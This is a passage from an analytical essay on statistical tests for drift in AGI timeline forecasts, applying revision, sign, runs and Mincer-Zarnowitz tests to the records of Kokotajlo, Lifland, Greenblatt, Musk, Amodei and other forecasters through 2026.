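Even a faultless forecaster's median date moves later while the event has not happened, so an analyst who tests median dates has to subtract the expected shift first. Few forecasters publish enough of their probability distribution to calculate that shift.

The probability of arrival by a fixed year has no such slippage, so the analyst can compare its mean revision directly with zero, as long as the record keeps milestones that have arrived and enters them at 100%. A year near the forecaster's first median leaves this probability the most room to move in both directions. The probability of arrival by 2100 may stay at 97% whatever happens, so it would hardly change if someone's median moved by three years.

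### Tests that need only the forecasts

Suppose a forecaster has published five probabilities that a milestone will arrive by 2030. These numbers are invented:

| Vintage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival by 2030 | 40% | 36% | 45% | 50% | 48% |
| Revision (points) | | −4 | +9 | +5 | −2 |

The simplest test compares the mean revision with its standard error:

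t = r̄ / (s / √n),

where r̄ is the mean revision, s is the standard deviation of the revisions and n is their number. Here r̄ is +2 points and s is 6.1, so the standard error is 6.1/√4, or about 3, and t is 0.66. With only four revisions, t would have to be above 3.2 or below −3.2 to pass the usual 5% threshold. If the revisions follow a bell curve, a forecaster with no drift at all would get a t at least this far from zero more than half the time. The probability rose by eight points overall, but nobody can claim a drift from it. With this much scatter, the mean revision would have had to be nearly ten points to count as significant.

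Economists run this test on the International Monetary Fund, which publishes growth forecasts in April and September. *An Evaluation of the World Economic Outlook Forecasts* (Timmermann, 2007) examined forecasts for 178 countries between 1990 and 2003. Between April and September, the IMF lowered its forecast of the next year's growth by an average of 0.2 percentage points in advanced economies and 0.5 in the Western Hemisphere group. The average revision was negative in six of the seven regions. If such a pattern is reliable, the forecaster can make the expected cut in April.

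Timmermann notes that a test on revisions needs no data on outcomes, which is why it suits AGI forecasts. He also points out that the theory assumes forecasting too high is exactly as bad as forecasting too low, so the result should be read with care. If a company suffers more from missing a sales forecast than it gains from beating one, its best choice is to publish a low forecast and raise it later, and the test will find a drift that the company intended.

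A more serious problem for AI milestones is that revisions can be very lopsided. For example, a forecaster might correctly think that a milestone has a 5% chance of arriving in any quarter, with 12 quarters left before the deadline. The probability of arrival in time is then 46%. If a year passes without the milestone, the forecaster's quarterly updates will be 43%, 40%, 37% and 34%. These revisions are all close to −3 points, so the standard error is tiny and t is about −30. An analyst using the test would conclude that the forecasts were biased, even though the forecaster made no mistake. This had an 81% chance of happening, which is the chance of four quarters without an arrival. The sample is missing the rare jump to 100% that balances the small falls. The analyst needs many separate questions, including some in which the milestone arrived, before the mean test is reliable.

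Nordhaus's test looks for momentum. It regresses each revision on the one before:

rₜ = a + b·rₜ₋₁ + error.

If the forecaster uses all the available information, b is zero. As Chang, de Bruijn and colleagues (2013) note, economists usually interpret a positive b as smoothing, meaning that the forecaster spreads one change of mind over several vintages, and a negative b as overreaction. The invented series has only three pairs of successive revisions, so the estimate of b would have to be almost 13 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. The estimate is −0.46, with a standard error of 0.70.

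Errors in the record push b below zero. If one entry is mistakenly three points too high, the revision into it is three points too high and the next is three points too low, which looks like an overreaction followed by a correction. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found that the forecasting site's revisions tended to reverse on questions with few predictions, which it attributed to noise. The largest questions had slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1. An analyst who turned FutureSearch's guessed ranges into probabilities would add similar noise, which could hide real momentum.

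These tests are members of one family. If pₜ is a faultless forecaster's probability, then

E[f × (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)] = 0

for any quantity f that the forecaster already knew at time t. Setting f to 1 gives the test of the mean revision, and setting it to the previous revision gives Nordhaus's test. Augenblick and Rabin set it to 2p − 1 for their comparison of movement and uncertainty. In their simulations, that choice was better than Nordhaus's at catching people who overreact to news or give too little weight to what they already knew. They expect Nordhaus's to do better when a forecaster overreacts and then corrects the mistake in the next vintage. Anyone using Nordhaus's test also has to decide how long a period is, and a forecaster who has momentum from month to month may have none from year to year.

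The *sign test* ignores the size of the revisions and counts their directions. If each revision is equally likely to go either way, the chance that all n go the same way is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. The factor of 2 is there because the analyst would have been equally struck by a run in the other direction. Five in a row gives 6.3%, and six gives 3.1%, so a forecaster needs six revisions in the same direction, with no exceptions, before the result falls below 5%. For a mixed record of k revisions in the commoner direction, the formula (when the two counts differ) is

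p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The invented series has two rises and two falls, an even split, so it gives no evidence of drift.

One huge revision cannot dominate the sign test. But the test assumes that upward and downward revisions are equally likely, which, as Lewis argued, good forecasting does not require. In the example with a 5% chance per quarter, six falls in a row have a 74% chance, whereas the sign test assumes a chance of 1 in 64. Using probabilities instead of median dates corrects the average revision but does not fix this problem.

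The *runs test* considers the order of the revisions. A run is an unbroken series in one direction, so later, later, earlier, later contains three. With n₁ revisions later and n₂ earlier in random order, the expected number of runs is

2n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) + 1.

Fewer runs than expected under random ordering suggest momentum, and more suggest reversals. Suppose a forecaster moves a date later five times and then earlier five times. The sign test detects no drift because the split is even. But there are only two runs, compared with an expected six, and random ordering would produce so few less than 1% of the time. Including the equally unlikely case of constant alternation raises the probability to 1.6%.

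Forecasts that moved later through 2025 and earlier in 2026 could show this pattern, but there are usually too few revisions to tell. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later four times and then earlier in April 2026, which makes two runs. If one of five revisions goes the opposite way from the rest, two runs occur 40% of the time by chance. When all the revisions go the same way, there is always one run, which is also the number expected, so the runs test cannot detect a steady drift. The test can also mislead when a probability falls in many small steps and occasionally jumps, because such a series contains few runs even if the forecaster is faultless.

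### Tests that need outcomes

Once events have resolved, the analyst can test errors. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed regressing the outcome A on the forecast P:

A = α + βP + error.

For a good forecaster, α is 0 and β is 1, so the outcome equals the forecast on average at every forecast value. A joint test checks both conditions. If they fail, the estimates of α and β can be used to correct the next forecast by replacing P with α + βP.

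The regression can detect a fault that the average error misses. Suppose someone forecasts a score of 20% on hard AI benchmarks and 80% on easy ones, and the results are 30% and 70%. The errors average to zero, but β is 0.67 and α is 16.7 because the forecaster exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of benchmark. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target? (2025)* cites Holden and Peel's argument that α = 0 and β = 1 are sufficient for unbiasedness. This example shows that they are not necessary, so a forecaster can fail the test without leaning one way on average. Testing the mean error by itself checks for such a lean.

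Mincer and Zarnowitz split the mean squared error into a part due to bias, a part due to a wrong slope and an unpredictable remainder. They applied this method to American business forecasts for 1953–63. One group's forecasts of consumer spending averaged $288 billion against an actual $296 billion, and this bias accounted for about three quarters of the squared error. Mincer and Zarnowitz also warned that a high correlation between forecasts and outcomes proves little when both follow a strong trend. If AI companies' revenue grows several-fold a year, even careless forecasts will correlate closely with it, so an analyst should test growth rates instead.

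The regression can also mislead when P is the average of a panel's forecasts. If each forecaster has only part of the available information, the slope for their average can differ from 1 even when each uses that information efficiently. The review *Forecasting (2020)* describes an exchange from the 1980s about this case.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, combined errors and revisions. They regressed the error in a panel's average forecast on the panel's latest revision:

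outcome − new forecast = c + β × (new forecast − old forecast) + error.

If β is positive, the outcome tends to lie further in the direction the panel has just moved, so the panel moved too little. A negative β means that it moved too far. For American inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, they found a β of 1.23 with a standard error of 0.50. If a panel of AI forecasters behaved the same way and raised its forecast of a benchmark score from 50% to 60%, the expected final score would be about 72%.

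Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that β can measure how slowly forecasts incorporate news. If the panel's new average gives weight λ to its old forecast and 1 − λ to what a fully informed forecaster would say, then β = λ/(1 − λ). Their estimate implies a λ of 0.55, so the panel gave less than half the weight to new information. But they point out that concern for reputation would give the same regression. A forecaster who knows the best estimate but dislikes contradicting last quarter's forecast might minimize the expected squared error plus α times the squared revision. The forecaster's errors would then equal α times the revision on average. A β of 1.23 could therefore mean that forecasters learned slowly, or that they learned quickly but were reluctant to revise their forecasts.

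A panel's average forecast can also move too little even when each member's forecast moves too far. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the regression on 22 series of American economic and financial forecasts, for individuals and for the average. Individuals typically overreacted, while the average generally underreacted. Suppose two forecasters each learn a different fact, and each fact justifies raising the forecast by 4 points. If each raises theirs by 5, both overreact, but the average rises by only 5 when the two facts together justify 8. So if a survey's median underreacts, that is no reason to think that Kokotajlo or Lifland does.

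A β estimated in one period may not hold in another. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, which describes research with the economist Roman Frydman, reports that they do not. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that forecasters took in news faster during recessions and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If AI forecasters also take in news faster when it is dramatic, a correction estimated in a quiet year would be too large in a busy one.

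The main obstacle to testing AGI forecasts is the lack of outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. Researchers can run regressions on outcomes for benchmark scores and revenue, but for forecasts of dates, the sample would disproportionately consist of events that happened early.

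### How much evidence is enough

A test that finds no drift may simply have had too few revisions to work with. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a drift that really exists. Suppose a forecaster has a strong lean, so that each revision has an 80% chance of going later and the revisions are independent. The sign test would perform as follows:

| Revisions | Split needed for a result below 5% | Chance of detecting the lean |
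|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–0 | 26% |
| 9 | 8–1 | 44% |
| 12 | 10–2 | 56% |
| 20 | 15–5 | 80% |

With six revisions, the test would miss this forecaster's drift about three times out of four. Collecting 20 revisions takes five years at one per quarter, and few people have published forecast dates for AI on such a schedule.

The test of the mean also uses the sizes of the revisions, but it still needs a lot of data. With the scatter of the invented series, it would need about 72 revisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a drift of 2 points per revision. No single question could supply that many, because a probability that starts at 40% and rises by 2 points each time reaches 100% after 30 revisions, so the evidence has to come from several questions. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts (1997)* proposed pooling forecasts of different events for Nordhaus's test when each event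 has only a few.

Pooling people is less helpful than it looks, since forecasters react to the same news and to one another. If every pair of forecasters has a correlation of ρ between their revisions, the average of n forecasters contains as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, fifty forecasters count as about three. Adding more people hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, here 3.3.

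FutureSearch's chart has this weakness. Its author connected the 2026 shift to earlier dates with rapid progress at Anthropic. If all the forecasters were responding to that progress, their agreement shows that the news was important, but it amounts to little more than one observation of which way forecasters move. A cautious analyst would average the revisions within each period and count each period as one observation. The chart's four dates then give three observations, a move earlier, a move later and another move earlier, and no test can find a drift in those.

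The same caution applies to agreement between methods. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all shifted towards earlier AGI, and argue that consistency across independent methods strengthens the signal. Agreement strengthens it only to the extent that the methods are independent. Survey respondents and traders read about the same AI models, and some read one another's forecasts.

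More data from the same period can also make an estimate of drift seem more reliable than it is. Recording a forecast daily instead of quarterly produces more revisions, but the total change is the same. The extra entries help measure how much the forecast fluctuates, but add little information about its drift.

Running many tests creates the opposite danger. If an analyst runs six independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, on a forecaster with no fault, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. Tests on the same record overlap, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. Coibion and Gorodnichenko similarly criticize economists who try one variable after another until something predicts the errors. An analyst interested in drift should name the mean revision as the main test in advance and treat the other tests as supporting evidence.

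### Lists of famous predictions

Some websites grade well-known predictions as right or wrong. *AI Forecast Ledger's Every AI forecast, graded against reality (2026)* logs what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 4, 2026, it had graded five of its 11 entries and counted one as a hit, the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remarks on replacing radiologists, Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

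All four missed forecasts overestimated AI, whereas Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated it. How the forecasts were selected could explain much of the difference. Suppose forecasters' dates for a milestone follow a bell curve centred on the true date, with a standard deviation of three years, so that the group as a whole has no bias. If a website records only the earliest tenth of the dates because they make the best headlines, those dates will be more than five years too early on average. A list of the most dismissive predictions would have the opposite bias.

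Selecting forecasts for their prominence can also create a false drift in revisions. An unusually early date often results partly from passing enthusiasm or misjudged evidence. When the people who gave such dates reconsider, they will tend to move later, towards everyone else. A record that begins with the most striking forecasts of 2025 could therefore show dates moving later even if forecasters in general had no such tendency.

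Forecasts can also be hard to grade. Hinton had said that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, and that people should stop training them. The Ledger tested whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and marked the forecast as missed after finding that their number in the United States grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. That settles the question about jobs and the advice about training, but testing whether deep learning reads scans better than radiologists requires a different measurement. Grading forecasts only as hits or misses also ignores the forecaster's confidence, so a 30% chance and a near-certainty can receive the same mark.

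Anyone compiling vintages could copy the Ledger's practice of linking each entry to archived sources, stating how the site will grade it and keeping a dated log of changes to the verdict. To test for drift, the Ledger would need a rule for choosing forecasts that does not depend on how striking they are, such as taking every forecast made by people on a list drawn up beforehand. It would also need each person's later forecasts of the same event.

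## Individual forecasters and company leaders

Kokotajlo and Lifland have the fullest public records of how their AGI forecasts changed. The AI Futures Project compiled their median dates up to January 2026, starting in 2018 for Kokotajlo and 2021 for Lifland, and quoted the original statement for many of them. The table below adds the group's later updates. AGI here means TED-AI, although the older statements used looser terms.

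| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (reconstructed) | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (reconstructed) | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
| December 2024 | | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | |
| February 2025 | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
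| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 (inferred) | about mid-2033 (inferred) |
| August 2026 | about the end of 2028 (inferred) | |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the group | same |

The first two median dates in Kokotajlo's record are guesses that the AI Futures Project made years later. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, which the project read as a median of roughly 2070. By early 2020 he had raised the chance to 40%, which it read as a median of 2050. Under a constant hazard rate, the same probabilities give medians of about 2061 and 2047, so the revision could be 14 years instead of 20. The next date, 2030, comes from an actual statement, but one about the "point of no return". Both 20-year revisions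 in his record therefore depend on a guess. Lifland's 2060 is also indirect, because it comes from his statement that he roughly shared the view of Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, who gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060.

The 2026 TED-AI dates also have to be inferred, because the group's headlines were about the Automated Coder. In April, the AI Futures Project added that both men's TED-AI medians had moved about 1.5 years sooner, which gives mid-2029 and mid-2033. For August, a reader's comment on the update by Lifland and colleagues put Kokotajlo's TED-AI median less than 2.5 years away, so before mid-February 2029. Lifland and colleagues later recalled that in August Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything should not arrive before one that beats them at AI research,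 so his TED-AI median must have been around the end of 2028. That is about half a year earlier than in April, though some of the change may come from the new condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

### What moved the dates before 2026

In 2021 Lifland forecast late dates partly because he suspected that people drawn to AI safety lean towards short timelines. He then moved his forecast earlier five times in a row. In July 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks for mathematics and general knowledge. He thinks he moved to 2038 probably because progress, such as GPT-4, was faster than he expected. In December 2024, AI did better than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and an early version of the group's forecasting model gave shorter timelines than he expected. But he attributes his move in mid-2024 at least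 partly to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines, which is not direct evidence about AI as a test score is.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI dropped to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI in late 2022, and he still gave 2027 in January 2025. Two years without AGI should by themselves have pushed the date later, so he must have come to expect somewhat faster progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later during 2025, in large part because they were rethinking their methods. Kokotajlo first moved his because of an argument Lifland made, and his August date of "~EOY 2029" followed a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland moved to 2033 in July after correcting the group's model and accounting for "downlift" (evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down). He moved to 2035 in November because of early results from the model's replacement, the AI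 Futures Model.

The group published that model at the end of December 2025. It extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will be able to do all the coding at an AI company, then simulates how much faster AI research would go after that. Its dates for full coding automation were about three years later than those from the group's April 2025 model, mostly because it assumed AI would speed up AI research less before that point.

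Both forecasters adjusted the model's output. Lifland put the Automated Coder about 1.5 years later than the model did, but he put TED-AI 1.5 years earlier because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. He had also chosen a later date than the model in April 2025, when he said 2030 for a "superhuman coder" and the old model gave December 2028. In August 2026 he told readers of the AI Futures Project that he was glad he had made that adjustment, since 2030 now looked closer to the truth.

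### The January 2026 press reports

The *AI 2027* scenario was never the whole team's median forecast, though newspapers covered the new model as a retreat from it. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the scenario, described it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", and most of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

Besides comparing a modal year with newer medians, the reports mixed up the forecasters. The model's website used Lifland's settings by default, and the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. It has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian summary of the Guardian's story, repeated the mistake. It reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved autonomous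 coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. By October, a simpler and less accurate version had appeared in Voss's *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (2026), which said that Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034.

That would be a delay of seven years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by only about two and a half years, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. The errors added the other four and a half. Starting at the mode instead of the median added one year, and ending at a date for superintelligence based on Lifland's settings added about three and a half. Lifland's own median moved further than Kokotajlo's, by about three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but this version of the story nearly tripled Kokotajlo's delay.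 It was also out of date, because Kokotajlo had moved his dates earlier in both April and August.

### Three moves earlier in 2026

In the April revision, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements with a faster trend, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had performed in line with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

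Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from completing three-year tasks with 80% reliability to completing one-year tasks, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement shortens his forecast by about six months, a third of his 18-month revision. METR's measurements could not have settled which requirement was right, so that third of the revision was a judgement.

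In August, the group added two methods that do not rely on time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters trust most, extrapolates *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If U is today's uplift, U* the uplift at which a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI, and D the time in which U − 1 doubles, then the wait is

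D × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months, which puts the Automated Coder 21 months away, in May 2028. This date depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff survey suggested an uplift of 4, and the group derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from the company's surveys. Those figures would bring the date forward to about May 2027. An uplift of 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a study of programmers, would push it back to May 2029 even with Kokotajlo's doubling time.

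The full model with all three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for more confidence. His median for the Automated Coder became November 2027 and Lifland's January 2030, each about half a year earlier than in April. The agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his own inputs. Forecasters with this bias will revise too little each time, so their next revision will tend to go in the same direction.

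Their next revision went the same way and was much larger. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had a probability of under 4% even in Kokotajlo's distribution. The assumption behind the previous winter's delays, that AI would do little to speed up research before it could do all the coding, now looked wrong. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a post of his that Zvi quoted.

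The group's summary did not give each member's TED-AI median, but both members' forecasts have clearly moved earlier. In August, Lifland gave even the Automated Coder only a 10% chance of arriving before mid-2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, so his chance of TED-AI before 2028 must have been well below 35%, which is now the bottom of the group's range. Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher was the end of 2028, and he now expects one in 2027. If he is also at the high end of the group's range for TED-AI, as he usually is, his median for AGI is 2027 again, as it was in 2022.

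Whether the evidence justified such a large move is disputed. METR said it would not be surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.2 times, which few people would have found surprising. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, and that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure.

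Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that people had updated too quickly. He had earlier published an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but changed his mind for several reasons. One is that Anthropic has probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which makes sense when AI makes each researcher more productive. Running at twice the usual trend in experimental computing would make progress about 1.24 times faster without any extra help from AI. He also distrusts the staff polls in which Anthropic's researchers reported working up to 12 times faster. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using its best AI instead of an older model, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its people. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI makes them only about 1.3 times faster.

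His objection about milestones matters most for the AGI series. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate that research, but expect AI to get stuck on work where data are harder to collect. METR's report contains no evidence against that expectation, so it is better evidence for a superhuman AI researcher arriving early than for TED-AI arriving early.

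Zvi complains that people should have updated months earlier. If forecasters were catching up slowly, as he suggests, their next revisions should tend to move to earlier dates again. If they overreacted to one report, as Tadepalli's criticism implies, their next revisions should tend to move to later dates. Zvi allows for some of both, since he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are going too far. Anyone testing this on the 2027 updates should write down their prediction before those updates appear.

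### Testing the two records

Kokotajlo's median moved ten times between 2018 and August 2026, first four times earlier, then four times later, then twice earlier. Six earlier moves and four later ones are not evidence of a lean in either direction (sign test, p = 0.75). The order is more suggestive of a pattern, because the moves form only three runs in the same direction. If the order were random, there would be a 4.8% chance of three or fewer runs (10 of the 210 possible arrangements).

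That result is fragile. One of the four later moves, from "~EOY 2029" in August 2025 to "around 2030" in November, may be a product of rounding. Leaving out the November entry raises the chance to 10.7%. Other choices move it around too:

| Moves counted | Earlier | Later | Runs | Chance of so few runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, to August 2026 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4.8% |
| Same, without the November 2025 entry | 6 | 3 | 3 | 10.7% |
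| All, to November 2026 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3.3% |
| Same, without the November 2025 entry | 7 | 3 | 3 | 8.3% |
| Same, also without the two reconstructed dates | 5 | 3 | 3 | 14.3% |

These figures are one-sided and count only an unusually small number of runs. They overstate the evidence somewhat, because the passage of time alone produces runs of later moves and could explain most of Kokotajlo's delay up to January 2026.

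Nordhaus's regression, which uses the sizes of the moves, also weakly suggests momentum in Kokotajlo's record. For the moves from November 2020 to August 2026, the slope is 0.22, meaning that each revision was followed on average by another about a fifth as large in the same direction. The standard error is 0.42, so the true slope could easily be zero or negative. The mean revision over the same period is about 0.2 years earlier, with a standard error of 0.44, so there is no sign of a lean toward earlier or later dates.

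Someone who wants to find a lean can still get one by choosing where to start:

| Start of comparison | Change by January 2026 | Change by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 39.5 years earlier | 41.5 years earlier |
| November 2020 | 0.5 years later | 1.5 years earlier |
| December 2022 | 3.5 years later | 1.5 years later |
| April 2025 | 2.5 years later | 0.5 years later |

The press found a delay because it measured the change in his median from *AI 2027*. Measured from 2018, his median moved much earlier, but nearly all of that change comes from the two reconstructed dates. The first date supported by a statement made at the time is November 2020, and his median hardly changed over the next five years. If his median moves to 2027, which the November 2026 update makes likely, there would no longer be a delay since December 2022, and the change since April 2025 would be a move earlier.

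Lifland's revisions went more clearly in one direction, towards earlier dates. His AGI median moved earlier seven times and later twice (sign test, p = 0.18). This counts the change from April to November 2026 as a single move and ignores the apparent half-year step from "2035" to "January 2035". The moves form three runs of consecutive moves in the same direction, but with only two later moves, three or fewer runs would occur a quarter of the time by chance. Neither test shows a drift, but nine moves are too few for either to detect one reliably.

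Kokotajlo's and Lifland's records can't be treated as independent, because the two work in the same group, use the same model and persuade each other. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for uplift, for example, was partly a concession to Lifland and Greenblatt. One contributor to an AI Futures Project discussion attributed the gap between their dates mostly to a "pure vibes-level difference" about how soon today's coding agents will lead to an Automated Coder, along with a few of the model's settings. Their dates have moved in the same direction in every period since April 2025, so they count as little more than one forecaster in a test for drift.

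### Ryan Greenblatt

Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. His updates are useful because he explains in detail what he had expected, and because they are less tied to the AI Futures Model. At the start of 2025, he thought very fast progress was plausible and that by August AI might be able to do eight-hour software tasks half the time.

That did not happen, and in the August 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. Progress had not been slow, since METR's time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, against 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. A forecaster's date can move later during a year of record progress if they had expected even more. Greenblatt considered whether the steady trend should at least raise the chance of full automation by 2033, but decided that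 the lack of the expected jump mattered more.

In 2026 he revised his view in the other direction, writing in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI was further along, and advancing faster, than he had thought. He had expected AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can manage, to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tests. The actual factor seemed to be around 20, and he found more than 100 plausible. If horizons double every four months, a fivefold underestimate amounts to about nine months of progress. But on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thought horizons were two or three times shorter than on METR's tests.

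In a comment under the AI Futures Project's April update, apparently by Greenblatt, the writer first put his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking more closely, he said they were close to Lifland's, with an earlier date for Automated Coder and a later one for TED-AI, and added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". A record that included both statements would contain a revision not prompted by new evidence. Another reader noticed that the writer now seemed to have shorter timelines than at the start of 2025, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland had only partly reversed their delays.

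If METR is right, Greenblatt was still too cautious about 2026. Zvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. His probabilities fell in 2025 and rose in 2026, like those of the AI Futures Project and partly for the same reasons. His record therefore adds detail about the news behind these revisions, but not much independent evidence about which way forecasters lean.

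### Musk, Amodei and other company leaders

Company leaders rarely publish medians. They give a year or a number of years, often in an interview, and seldom explain how it relates to their previous forecast. People often suspect that these leaders always predict AGI the same number of years away. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have made enough dated statements to test this.

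| Date | Speaker | Statement | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Musk | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | under 5 years |
| March 2024 | Musk | AI "smarter than any single human next year", probably | up to 1.8 years |
| January 2026 | Musk | AI smarter than any human "by the end of this year", or "no later than next year" | 1–2 years |
| October 2024 | Amodei | powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | at least 1.2 years |
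| March 2025 | Anthropic | powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" | about 1.5–2 years |
| January 2026 | Amodei | powerful AI "as little as 1–2 years away" | at least 1–2 years |

Musk made the first statement to the *New York Times*, the second on his social network X and the third at the World Economic Forum in Davos. His 2020 deadline fell in mid-2025, and in 2024 he still predicted 2025, so the date stayed roughly the same for almost four years. He postponed it by one or two years only after 2025 had ended. If we use the earlier of the two dates he gave in Davos, his forecast has slipped by about three months per year since 2020, or six months per year since 2024.

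Even a perfect forecaster's median could move later that fast, so the revisions don't prove bias. Musk's missed forecast is better evidence. He said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, then named another year after that one passed. But one missed forecast can't show whether a person who says "probably" is right less than half the time.

Amodei's forecasts come closer to staying a constant number of years ahead. He defines powerful AI roughly as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gave 2026 as the earliest date. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published fifteen months later, put the earliest date at about 2027. FutureSearch also counted him among the forecasters whose dates moved later between 2025 and 2026.

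But in both essays Amodei gave the earliest date he found plausible and said that it could take much longer. An earliest plausible date can't be in the past, so once it is close it has to move later as time passes. Someone could say "as little as a year or two" every January for a decade while their median moved earlier, later or not at all. These statements don't include Amodei's central forecast, so they can't show whether it has drifted.

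Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House is more useful because it stated what the company expected to happen. Late that year, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but wished it had defined the event better and offered intermediate predictions. He put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027, by his own definition, at about 6%. The predicted period has now begun. Mother Jones notes that AI has become superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, but Amodei's description of powerful AI covers most fields and long stretches of independent work.

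Other leaders have not moved their forecasts later either. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in March 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and in early 2026 that it might come within five years. That moved his forecast from 2030–2035 to about 2031 or earlier.

In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that it might fail completely at this goal, HotNews.ro reported. A goal differs from a forecast because a company can set a goal that it expects to miss, and can move it because of a budget or a change of strategy. If OpenAI postpones the date, that would be a change of plans, and an analyst would need a separate statement of what Altman expects before counting it as a forecast revision.

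## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and collected predictions

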